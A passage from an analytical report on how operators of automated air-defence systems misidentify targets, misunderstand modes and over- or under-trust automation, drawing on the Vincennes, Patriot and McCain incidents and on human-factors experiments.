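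The belief that the airliner was an F-14 began with equipment that queries an aircraft's transponder, which answers radio signals with a code. One operator selected the airliner's track as it left the airport and received a military code that American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The airliner had not sent it. The equipment accepted replies only from a set distance, which did not change as the selected aircraft moved. The operator left the track selected for almost 90 seconds, so the equipment was still accepting replies from the area around the airport while the airliner flew towards the ship. The investigators concluded that he had attributed a reply from another source to the airliner, possibly a military aircraft on the ground, since the weather that day carried radio signals unusually far.

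An operator announced a possible F-14, and a colleague typed "F-14" onto the track's label on the large shared screens. The main computer never held the military code for that track. When another operator, the tactical information coordinator, challenged the aircraft again, he got only a civilian code. Iranian military aircraft also used civilian codes, so this did not show whether the aircraft was civilian. One officer jumped up and said that it might be a commercial aircraft. The captain, Will Rogers, acknowledged him by raising his hand, but the label stayed. It gave no source or time, so nobody could tell from the large screens that it was based on one momentary reply.

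The altitude error is harder to explain. The radar data show the airliner climbing from about 11,000 feet, at a distance of 15 nautical miles, to almost 13,000 feet when the first missile left the ship. During that climb, the coordinator reported on the ship's voice circuit that the airliner was descending. The four large screens could show a track's position, course and speed but not its current altitude. An operator had to read the altitude from a small text display at his own console and remember earlier readings to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. Rogers did not normally use his text display. His air-defence adviser had one directly in front of him but did not check it, and later testified that he had no reason to doubt his colleagues.

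The shared screens didn't show altitude, which helps explain why nobody corrected the coordinator, but not why he reported a descent while the altitude on his own console was rising. A navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously bends new information to fit the story he already expects. The investigators also suggested a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out the distance to the aircraft, which was falling, and others took it for altitude, or that he may have mixed up the two numbers himself. A better display could have prevented some of that, since an upward arrow beside the altitude is hard to mistake for a distance.

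Some of the testimony that the aircraft was descending is weaker than it looks. Several crew members remembered the aircraft at about 7,800 feet. The radar recorded that altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, as the wreck fell, so at least some of the crew were probably remembering the aftermath.

The numbering of tracks may also have misled some of the crew. The computers first numbered the airliner 4474 and then changed this to 4131. About two minutes before the missiles hit, one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and got a different aircraft 110 nautical miles away, flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the airliner's speed as 445 and 450 knots, when it was about 380. The similarity to 448 could easily be a coincidence. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in which two aircraft shared the number 4131, but an operator could still have looked up the old number.

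The crew had several reasons to expect an attack. The navy had warned of one around the July 4 holiday, and Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. The crew was also in combat for the first time. One of the ship's guns had jammed, so an officer was turning the ship hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the gunboats. The turns threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. So many people were using the voice circuit that it was hard to get a message across.

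The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, saw the same aircraft climbing. Two of them took it for a pilgrim flight, and their captain judged that it was no threat. The comparison is rough because the *Sides* was not in the gun battle and the airliner was not heading straight for it, so its crew had an easier judgment to make and were under less stress.

On this evidence, the interface explains most of the crew's misidentification of the airliner as an F-14, while stress and expectation probably contributed more than the interface to the false reports that it was descending. Senior officers disagreed about how much those reports mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last one may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive in the time left, and argued that the crew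 would have treated an unidentified aircraft on that course the same way as an F-14. If Crowe was right, a clearer screen might not have saved the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data.

Aegis did not identify the aircraft, which also casts doubt on Puscas's account that the controllers were too confident in the system to challenge its identification. Crowe noted that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to tell one type of aircraft from another. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) attributes the case to bias against the automation. This is closer to what happened with the altitude, although Rogers and his adviser mainly failed to look at the computer's figures, rather than rejecting them.

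Fogarty called the performance of Aegis excellent, and he was right in the narrow sense that its data were accurate. He nevertheless recommended a redesign to show altitude on the large screens and a study of how to make the transponder equipment follow the selected track. Crowe wanted the screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, the secretary of defense promised modified displays and psychological testing of Aegis operators.

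The crew's errors also misled people far from the ship. Rogers's superior had no usable live data link, so he couldn't check the report of an F-14 before agreeing to the attack. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first told the public the aircraft had been diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and was outside its normal corridor.

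### Three levels of transparency

Showing altitude on the large screens would have given Rogers one more fact, but not the reason the label read "F-14". US Army researchers developed the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model to help designers decide what operators need to know about a machine's work. The model follows Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. At level 1, the operator can see the system's current and planned actions. Level 2 adds the reasons for those actions, including the constraints on the system. Level 3 adds the predicted outcomes and their uncertainty.

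Suppose the depot gun is in veto control and the software has just labelled track 31 hostile. An alert designed with the model might look like this:

| Level | Question | Alert for track 31 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the system doing? | Gun aimed at track 31 in veto control; will fire in 8 seconds |
| 2 | Why? | Speed and path match attack drones; no reply from a friendly transponder; camera picture too blurred to use |
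| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | Drone reaches fuel tanks in 20 seconds; 70% attack drone, 25% own inspection drone, 5% bird; last echo 1 second old |

An operator who sees only level 1 knows how long is left to press stop but has no help in deciding whether to do so. At level 2, the operator can see that the camera contributed nothing and that part of the case rests on a missing reply, which a broken transponder on an inspection drone would also explain. Level 3 makes the inspection drone the obvious alternative, and an operator who remembers that one is due back has a good reason to stop the gun.

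The operator has 8 seconds to read the whole alert, and its percentages help only if they are accurate. If they are, about 30 of every 100 such alerts involve something other than an attack drone, and 25 of those 30 are the depot's own aircraft. If the true share of attack drones is closer to half, a number that looks precise will mislead the operator. Even an accurate alert can fail if the classifier cannot access the flight schedule, because the system's explanation will be faithful to its reasoning but omit the most useful evidence.

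### Experiments on transparency, uncertainty and explanations

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) had participants command a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended a preferred plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of the eight, the agent's recommendation was wrong because of outside information such as the commander's intent. Performance and trust rose with transparency, but workload and response time did not.

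This result is more useful because the task had mistakes built into it. A participant who always accepted the preferred plan would have been right in only five of eight missions, so participants benefited from knowing when to disagree. But they were choosing between plans, which is slower and calmer than deciding whether to stop a gun.

Tests of related interfaces had similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) describes one interface for infantry working with a ground robot and another for managing a team of robotic vehicles. As transparency increased, people and machines performed better together, and participants' trust in the agent became more appropriate. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which similar benefits were possible without a higher workload. All of these interfaces follow the same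 model, so the studies are weaker evidence than the same number of unrelated experiments would be.

Showing uncertainty had more mixed effects. In the 2017 paper, participants' trust rose with transparency up to a point, but adding uncertainty did not raise it further. This is not a reason to hide uncertainty, since showing it shouldn't necessarily make people more trusting. Participants in a separate test seemed to find an interface less usable once it showed uncertainty, yet they performed better with it. A developer who asks soldiers which screen they prefer could therefore choose the worse one. In another Army test, more transparent displays did not significantly change how well people answered questions about the situation.

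Explanations can also make people accept bad advice. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues ran an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. Participants relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers if the model also gave sources, or if its explanation contradicted itself. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu, Zhou and colleagues studied people advised by an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not they were correct, and did not improve the combined accuracy of people and AI.

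These findings can be reconciled with the Army's. Mercado's participants had outside information to check a plan against, so knowing the agent's reasons helped them see what it had overlooked. An explanation that operators cannot check may only sound convincing. If that is the difference, "matches attack profile" is a poor explanation for the depot gun, because the operator has no way to check it. "No transponder reply" is better, because the operator can radio the inspection team and ask whether their transponder is working.

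None of these experiments required people to stop a weapon within seconds, and that time pressure is likely to matter. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, reviewed 100 studies of autonomous and remotely operated ships, whose supervisors also watch automation from a distance. They found that unsafe human actions were concentrated in emergencies and handovers of control, when there is least time to read. They propose a display that estimates the operator's condition and adjusts what it explains and when. This is sensible in principle, but it gives the operator another piece of automation to understand. Puscas similarly worries that dashboards explaining an AI's conclusions can weaken human control by adding complexity.

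### Alerts and symbols when many tracks appear at once

An explanation that works for one track may be useless when there are 20. If each track triggers a new alert every 10 seconds, the operator gets two alerts a second. Doroftei, De Cubber and Depreytere (2026), of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, address this problem directly in *Human Factors in the Design of Human–Machine Interfaces for Counter-Drone Systems*, drawing on European trials of counter-drone systems from several manufacturers.

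They recommend keeping the map, the tracks and the alerts visible at all times, with sensor panels one step away and logs further back. Symbols should keep the same colours and shapes, and fade as their data age. A cone ahead of each track can show where the drone is likely to go next, and small bars can show how much each sensor contributed to identifying it. At the depot, those bars would let the operator immediately tell the track on which radar and camera disagree from the one on which both are unsure. Selecting a track should also point the camera at it, and every high-priority alert should come with the latest picture, a short history of the track and any radio identification, so that the operator doesn't have to search through tabs.

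As the number of tracks grows, the software should group related alerts, limit repeat alerts from the same track and cluster low-priority objects, while keeping the labels of the main threats steady. The operator should also be able to replay the last 15 to 30 seconds and switch to a "focus mode" that shows only the most important target.

It is unclear how much any of these features helps. Doroftei and colleagues observed operators and systems in trials and write that pointing the camera in one action and putting the evidence in one place had a "clear, measurable impact". But they don't report the number of participants, any times or error rates, or any comparison of the same operators with and without a feature. They kept the systems anonymous to protect participants' confidentiality. Their checklist is a good source of designs to test, and they suggest measures to use, such as the time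 from an alert to a verified identification.

Several of the recommendations could also hide important information. For example, the paper advises designers to keep alerts unobtrusive if either their severity or their confidence is low. If the depot's designers rank alerts by multiplying the two, a possible bomb-carrying drone (severity 10, confidence 0.2) scores 2. A hobbyist's drone that is almost certainly filming the fence (severity 3, confidence 0.9) scores 2.7 and ranks higher. A simple remedy would be to guarantee a place near the top for anything that could kill people, however doubtful it is.

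A limit on repeated alerts can also hide new information. If the operator dismisses a track as a bird and the track then turns towards the fuel tanks, the software should not suppress the second alert as a repeat.

Focus mode, which removes everything except the main target from the screen, needs the most care. For the three minutes before he decided to fire, Rogers kept his large screen on the gunboats, which he considered the most urgent threat, and relied on what others told him about the aircraft. Focus mode would put the depot's operator in much the same position. The filtered screen would be safer if it still showed every track the gun was about to engage, with each track's altitude, direction and time since its last echo.

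## How operators misunderstand what the automation is doing

An operator can read every symbol on the depot gun's screen correctly and still misunderstand what the gun is doing, because the symbols mostly show what is in the sky. The operator also has to know which state the gun is in, which errors its classifier tends to make, what the gun will do next, and which decisions it leaves to people.

### Four mistakes about the automation

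Mode confusion means acting as if the system were in one operating state when it is in another. It is most likely when the same action has different results in different states. At the depot, if the operator does nothing, the gun holds fire under consent control but fires under veto control. Endsley's slides list the 1992 crash of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg as a possible case. The crew may have entered a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed, a 3.3-degree descent loses only about 800 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended about four times as fast as they intended.

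Operators can misjudge a system's limits when they aren't told about its known faults. Operational tests of Patriot, the US Army's ground-based air and missile defense system, showed that it could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, the army neither fixed the problem nor covered it in operators' training. Operators who had never heard of the problem had little reason to doubt the system's identification of a target before approving a shot.

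An operator who knows the system's mode and limits may still not foresee its next action. Suppose the depot gun has a "hold" switch, and the operator releases it intending only to be ready for an attack. If the designers made the gun resume any engagement already in its queue, the gun may fire at once.

People can also be wrong about who is responsible for a decision. In August 2017 the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* turned and hit an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier the captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode, which let crew at different stations take control. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller's thrust. According to Ding, the captain had got used to the backup mode partly because he couldn't understand some of the automated functions. The crew were also badly short of sleep. A similar mistake could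 occur at the depot if the operator assumed that headquarters had checked the inspection drones' schedule, while headquarters left that check to the operator.

### The shootdown of the Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which found eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot and its crew.

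Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of a reply from a friendly transponder. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many models available worldwide. The Tornado met them when it began its descent, at about 18,000 feet. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

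A transponder reply in the encrypted mode would have prevented the mistake. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power. The cockpit did not necessarily display this failure, and the crew didn't know about it. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode. The inquiry counted this as a factor too, although the codes would have helped only if the transponder could still reply in that mode.

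The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", meaning that it was cut off from its battalion headquarters, not that it fired by itself. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The crew had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring battery, and they had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

The operators saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them and had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had focused on generic threats, not on Iraqi ones or on how to recognise a false alarm. They launched, although the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. Waiting would have seemed reckless to anyone who believed the symbol.

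These operators meant to fire, and they do not seem to have confused one mode with another. They misunderstood the system's limits, believing it had recognized a missile when it had only found a match with a very broad description. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and found that the operators had followed procedures and the rules of engagement, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that they had complied with the rules of engagement, but listed those rules among the causes.

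### The shootdown of the F/A-18

On April 2 Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of what the operators did. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, and the army called him in after the shootdowns.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before Patriot fired again. They left the batteries in automatic mode against ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone made it ready. Radar interference then produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He only meant to prepare to fire, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available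 launcher fired. Near the expected target, the interceptor turned on its seeker, which found no ballistic missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

Hawley thinks the director either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Either way, the director didn't understand what his order would do. Commanders had introduced standby as a precaution, so that a person would decide whether to fire. In one respect it made things worse, because the director made that decision without realising it.

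The official findings differ from this account. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that two batteries misidentified the jet itself as an Iraqi missile and that soldiers violated launch procedures. Ding describes how both accounts could be partly right. When Patriot radars that are close together follow the same aircraft, their pulses can create a false missile track. In that case, the jet would have caused the false track, but the crew would not have mistaken the jet's own track for a missile.

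The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley says an army board recommended reprimanding the director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that a Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. These accounts can both be true if Central Command didn't follow the recommendation. Hawley considered the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

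| | Tornado | F/A-18, on Hawley's account |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | Real aircraft labelled an anti-radiation missile | False track labelled a ballistic missile |
| Identification failure | Transponder fault and missing codes | A working transponder might not have helped, since the track was not the jet's |
| Operating mode | Crew launched the missile | Automatic, with launchers on standby |
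| Training | Trust the system; little practice with false alarms | The same trust in the system; unclear whether anyone had practised the standby arrangement |
| Time to act | About one minute before launch | Until the launchers were ready; after that, only an abort in flight |

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents a person confirmed the engagement in semi-automatic mode. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18, this must have happened with the Tornado, since Patriot fired on only two friendly aircraft. Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents among 12 engagements, and Hawley counts two among 11. Ding's additional incident involved an American F-16 pilot who destroyed a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him.

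The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the secretary of defense, reviewed all three incidents. It warned that the data were often too thin to establish exact causes but identified three general shortfalls: transponder identification that performed very poorly, air-defence systems that shared too little information, and a largely automatic way of operating that suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 4,500 for a missile, crews would have faced about as many false missiles as real ones. The board conservatively counted eight successful interceptions and a probable ninth, but crews could learn nothing about the risk of such mistakes from those successes.

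### Comparing Patriot with Aegis

Kahn and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compare Patriot with the navy's Aegis to try to work out how much of this was due to the army and how much to the weapon. Both systems can identify tracks and can fire without further human action while a person watches. But army guidance from 2002 told crews to fight in automatic mode by default, and their training emphasised "rote drills". Aegis crews had several qualified sailors working to identify a track, even in an automatic mode, and a 1991 navy manual warned them that the transponder equipment might malfunction. Kahn and colleagues conclude that army policies favoured the machine's decisions while navy policies favoured people's, and that accidents happened under both.

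The comparison does not isolate organisation and training very well, partly because the machines also differ. Aegis crews can separately turn on automatic rules for querying transponders, assigning identities and removing false tracks. Patriot also separates automatic identification from automatic engagement, but Hawley describes its automatic engagement as mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where an operator can influence it. The contractor had adapted the logic from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft would be in the way.

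The missions differ too. In 2003 Patriot was assigned only to stop ballistic missiles, which Hawley says leave too little time for a person to direct each step. A cruiser has to tell apart aircraft of all kinds, and it carries a larger crew to do it. If a Patriot battery had copied the navy's procedures exactly, it might have avoided shooting down the Tornado but let a ballistic missile through.

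The documents also don't fit the incidents neatly. The navy manual appeared three years after the *Vincennes* shot down an airliner, so it can't show what that crew had learned, and the navy may have written the warning in response. Under the manual, sailors must also assume that a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply arrives. The Patriot crew did nearly the same with the Tornado.

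In December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, of the same class as the *Vincennes*, shot down an F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier and nearly hit another. Both crew members survived. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that navy investigators blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and poor cohesion. These findings support the claim that organisation matters, but they cast doubt on whether the navy had solved the problem.

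Ding's rival explanation is that the services bought both systems in the same faulty way. Contractors wrote the software to a fixed specification and got feedback from operators only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. In the 1970s, for example, an engineer on Aegis pushed for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and his managers turned him down. The shared process could explain why two services with different habits both had accidents. However, all but one of the cases Ding chose went wrong, so he can't say how often buying software this way produced a safe weapon.

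Hawley's history of Patriot is better evidence about training because the weapon stayed roughly the same throughout. When the army first fielded it in the 1980s, the guidance for crews was not to use automatic mode. After Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991, the army came to rely on that mode, reduced training and put less experienced crews in charge. Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper. But the software and the mission, which now included ballistic missiles, changed at the same time as the training, so nobody can say how much each change contributed.

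### The out-of-the-loop problem

Even a well-trained operator can lose track of what automation is doing by watching instead of acting. Human-factors researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. When a process fails, people who have been monitoring it may take control more slowly or with less understanding than people who have been running it themselves.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice. When the system failed, participants had to make decisions without it, and those with low situation awareness were slower to decide. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of the loss was the change from actively working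 out an answer to passively receiving one.

If they are right, keeping operators busy is not enough. An operator at the depot who acknowledges every alert may still not be working out what the tracks are. An operator who assigns a provisional identity before seeing the classifier's label has to think about the flight schedule and the camera picture, but this takes time and may be impossible when several drones attack at once.

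*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance* describes a related experiment in which 30 people controlled a simulated process while watching a gauge. The experiment varied the level of automation, from low to full, and the share of time it ran. The level affected situation awareness and performance on the main task more than the share of time did. The share of time mainly affected how hard people felt they were working and how well they watched the gauge. Neither experiment involved weapons, but for the depot this suggests that an hour of manual control in every shift would improve an operator's understanding less than a design that always leaves the operator some part of the decision.

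The out-of-the-loop problem only partly fits the Patriot shootdowns. It predicts slow reactions, but the crew that shot down the Tornado fired too soon, and the tactical director gave his order too readily. The operators' poor understanding of what the automation was doing fits better. The general who asked for Hawley's help described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

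### Learned classifiers

Patriot's criteria were too broad, but a trainer who knew them could have told the crew that a descending aircraft with a dead transponder might look like an anti-radiation missile. The depot gun's classifier learned from examples, and even its designers may have no short rule of that kind to pass on. If they don't, operators can only judge the classifier by its record.

That record can mislead them badly. Suppose that 2% of the depot's tracks appear in unusual conditions, such as heavy snow, and that the classifier is wrong about half of these but only one in 1,000 of the others. Its overall accuracy is about 98.9%. If unusual tracks arrive at random, the chance that an operator sees none among the first 50 is

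$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$$

More than a third of new operators would see 50 tracks without meeting the condition in which the label is no better than a coin toss. In practice, snow is concentrated in winter, so an operator who started in summer might see thousands of correct labels before the first snowfall. That operator would have good reason to trust the gun in summer but no way to tell that the reason no longer applied once it snowed.

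*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) discusses how operators misunderstand a system at the edge of the conditions it was designed for. The paper, by engineers at Synoptix, illustrates its argument with an invented air traffic control system rather than an experiment. In this example, operators who can't understand the system's advice in time may ignore all of it or follow it anyway.

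They also point out that a small change in the input can sometimes flip the output. If the depot gun labels a track hostile whenever its score exceeds 50%, a score drifting between 49% and 51% makes the symbol flicker. Designers can steady it by turning the label on when the score rises to 60% and off only when it falls to 40%. But then a track with a score of 50% may or may not be labeled hostile, depending on its earlier score, and the operator has one more hidden rule to learn.

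### Remedies and the evidence for them

Fewer modes would give operators fewer chances to confuse them. The evidence for this comes mostly from accidents like the *McCain*'s, where the backup mode removed safeguards and let several stations take control. After the collision, the navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls to touch screens, and decided to add physical throttles. The survey shows what sailors prefer, but not whether they make fewer errors with throttles. Experiments on automation also complicate the case for fewer modes because they support intermediate levels of control, and a weapon that offered all of those levels would have more modes. A reasonable compromise for the depot gun is to keep only two modes but leave the operator something to decide in both.

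A warning about the change of state would probably have helped in the F/A-18 case. If the director's screen had shown that readying a launcher would fire at the ballistic missile track, he could have withheld the order or changed the mode first. No experiment on Patriot supports this, and a warning works only if people notice it; the *McCain*'s crew ignored alerts because the display was too crowded to interpret. For the depot gun, it would be safer to require a separate confirmation before any switch to veto control, and to show which tracks the gun would then engage.

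Stated operating limits are most useful when they describe what an operator will see, so "not validated in heavy snow" is better than an overall accuracy figure. Larwood and colleagues suggest that the system should notify its operator as it nears the edge of its intended conditions, but concede that detecting the edge may be difficult and that checking such limits remains an open research problem. The depot gun could easily have a snow sensor, but designers can't fit sensors for conditions they haven't thought of. The army already knew of one of Patriot's limits from its tests, and adding a sentence about it to the training course would have taken very little effort. It is harder to say whether that would have changed the crew's decision within a minute.

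Practice with failures has the most direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. After 2003 the army added incidents like the two shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to query the system's labels. Yet Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred when crews tested new software, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, so the training may have reduced mistakes without eliminating them. He thinks courses remained too short and the army moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. His report also suggests that practising only known failures is not enough. If the depot's trainers always use a mislabelled inspection drone on the same route home, the crew will learn to recognise the exercise, and may still fire on a friendly drone that approaches from the other side.

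## How operators come to trust too much or too little

Even an operator who understands the depot gun's modes and knows its usual errors must decide, each time a track turns red, whether to accept the label. That decision depends on how accurate the operator thinks the label is and how well they expect to judge the track without it. Either belief can be wrong, and people don't always act on their beliefs.

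### Confidence, stated trust and reliance

Self-confidence here means an operator's belief that he or she can identify a track unaided. Stated trust is what the operator says about the machine, usually on a questionnaire. Reliance is whether the operator accepts, checks or overrides the machine's label. A researcher who measures one of these can easily draw the wrong conclusion about another.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which participants' stated trust in an automated aid contradicted their reliance on it. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on six others.

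On average, participants followed 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or map would have shown that they were wrong. Only one person followed none. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants estimated that the aid's instructions were right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. A reviewer who saw only the questionnaire would have concluded that they were too sceptical of the aid, and would have missed how often they followed it when it was wrong.

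Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. But students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84. Removing the aid would have prevented the errors it caused but lowered the total score.

Operators are sometimes right to rely almost completely on a machine. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, whom the US Navy tells to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch. The flight computer sets the aircraft's angle more reliably than even an elite pilot, and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. Unlike the depot's classifier, the flight computer does one narrow job under conditions its designers know well.

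### What changes trust and reliance

The largest experiment on these questions is a survey of about 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*). Participants judged whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. After most answers, they received advice and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

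People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for people with perfect practice scores. Horowitz and Kahn treat the practice score as a measure of self-confidence. But it also measures skill, and a skilled person has good reason to change fewer answers.

Experience with AI had a less obvious effect. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI think they understand it, while people who know more also know its limits. The pattern alone doesn't show this, because changing an answer was a mistake only when the advice was wrong. The results for participants who had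 done badly during practice are better evidence. They used the advice more accurately as their background in AI increased, with accuracy rising from about 50% to nearly 70%. However, few people were at the expert end of the scale, and only 25 participants got full marks on both questions that tested knowledge of AI.

Participants who said they distrusted AI in general paid little attention to whether the survey described this particular AI as well tested. Those who reported more trust changed their answers substantially more often when it did. If the depot's operators are similar, good test results will have little effect on those who distrust AI in general.

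Trust built on one machine can also carry over to another. Kahn and colleagues, in their paper comparing Patriot with Aegis, cite research in which drivers who started with more capable automation brought their trust to other, possibly less capable systems. They also quote a former president of Tesla who got so comfortable with the company's Autopilot that he missed motorway exits while reading emails. An operator who comes to the depot from a unit with a better gun might need to learn to trust the depot's gun less.

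Trust may fall faster after an error than it rises after a success. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that allows for this difference, built with data from 51 people who supervised simulated search robots. As a simplified example, suppose an operator's trust in a gun rises by one point after each correct label and falls by ten after each wrong one. Trust would grow only if more than 10 in 11 labels were right, so the operator would gradually lose trust in a gun that was right nine times in ten.

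Workload seems to have a modest effect on reliance. In Horowitz and Kahn's harder rounds, which gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft, participants changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often. Changing their answers more often was probably reasonable, since they had less information. The survey did not measure whether their confidence fell. Skitka found that people can rely on a machine without feeling that it saves them any work. Participants with the aid reported as much difficulty and effort as those without it, and followed the moving target no better.

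Evidence is mixed on whether holding operators accountable for their decisions makes them check more. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students did a simulated combat identification task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters held accountable. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put pilots of highly automated aircraft through simulated flights and found that imposing accountability had no significant effect. In a later analysis, pilots who already felt accountable checked more, but this may be because conscientious people tend both to feel responsible and to check.

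How often the depot's operators override the system's labels would depend heavily on which errors they had to answer for. If the army holds an inquiry after every mistaken shot but not after every missed drone, operators have a reason to override correct labels as well as incorrect ones.

The order in which information appears could be just as important. Skitka's participants saw the aid's instruction alongside the gauges, before answering, and followed 65% of the wrong instructions. Participants in the nine-country survey had to answer before they saw any advice, and changed their answers only 23% of the time. The order may not explain this difference, because the tasks were very different, Skitka's aid was usually right, and neither experiment varied the order.

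### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). The cadets were volunteers from a compulsory international relations course and received a tiny amount of course credit. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

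The main result comes from the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. When the advice was wrong, the predicted chance of switching to the wrong answer was 8.3% for a cadet (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for a member of the public (15.0% to 21.3%). The intervals do not overlap. Kahn and colleagues give more prominence to two lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%. These seem to be the same errors as a share of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right, so they understate how often wrong advice misled people.

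That denominator causes a bigger problem for the finding on algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. For the cadets, that is 229 of 516 trials. But the advice should have been correct in only about half of the 516, or 258, so the cadets would have rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The count much more likely includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. The experiment therefore can't show whether cadets are too reluctant to accept good advice.

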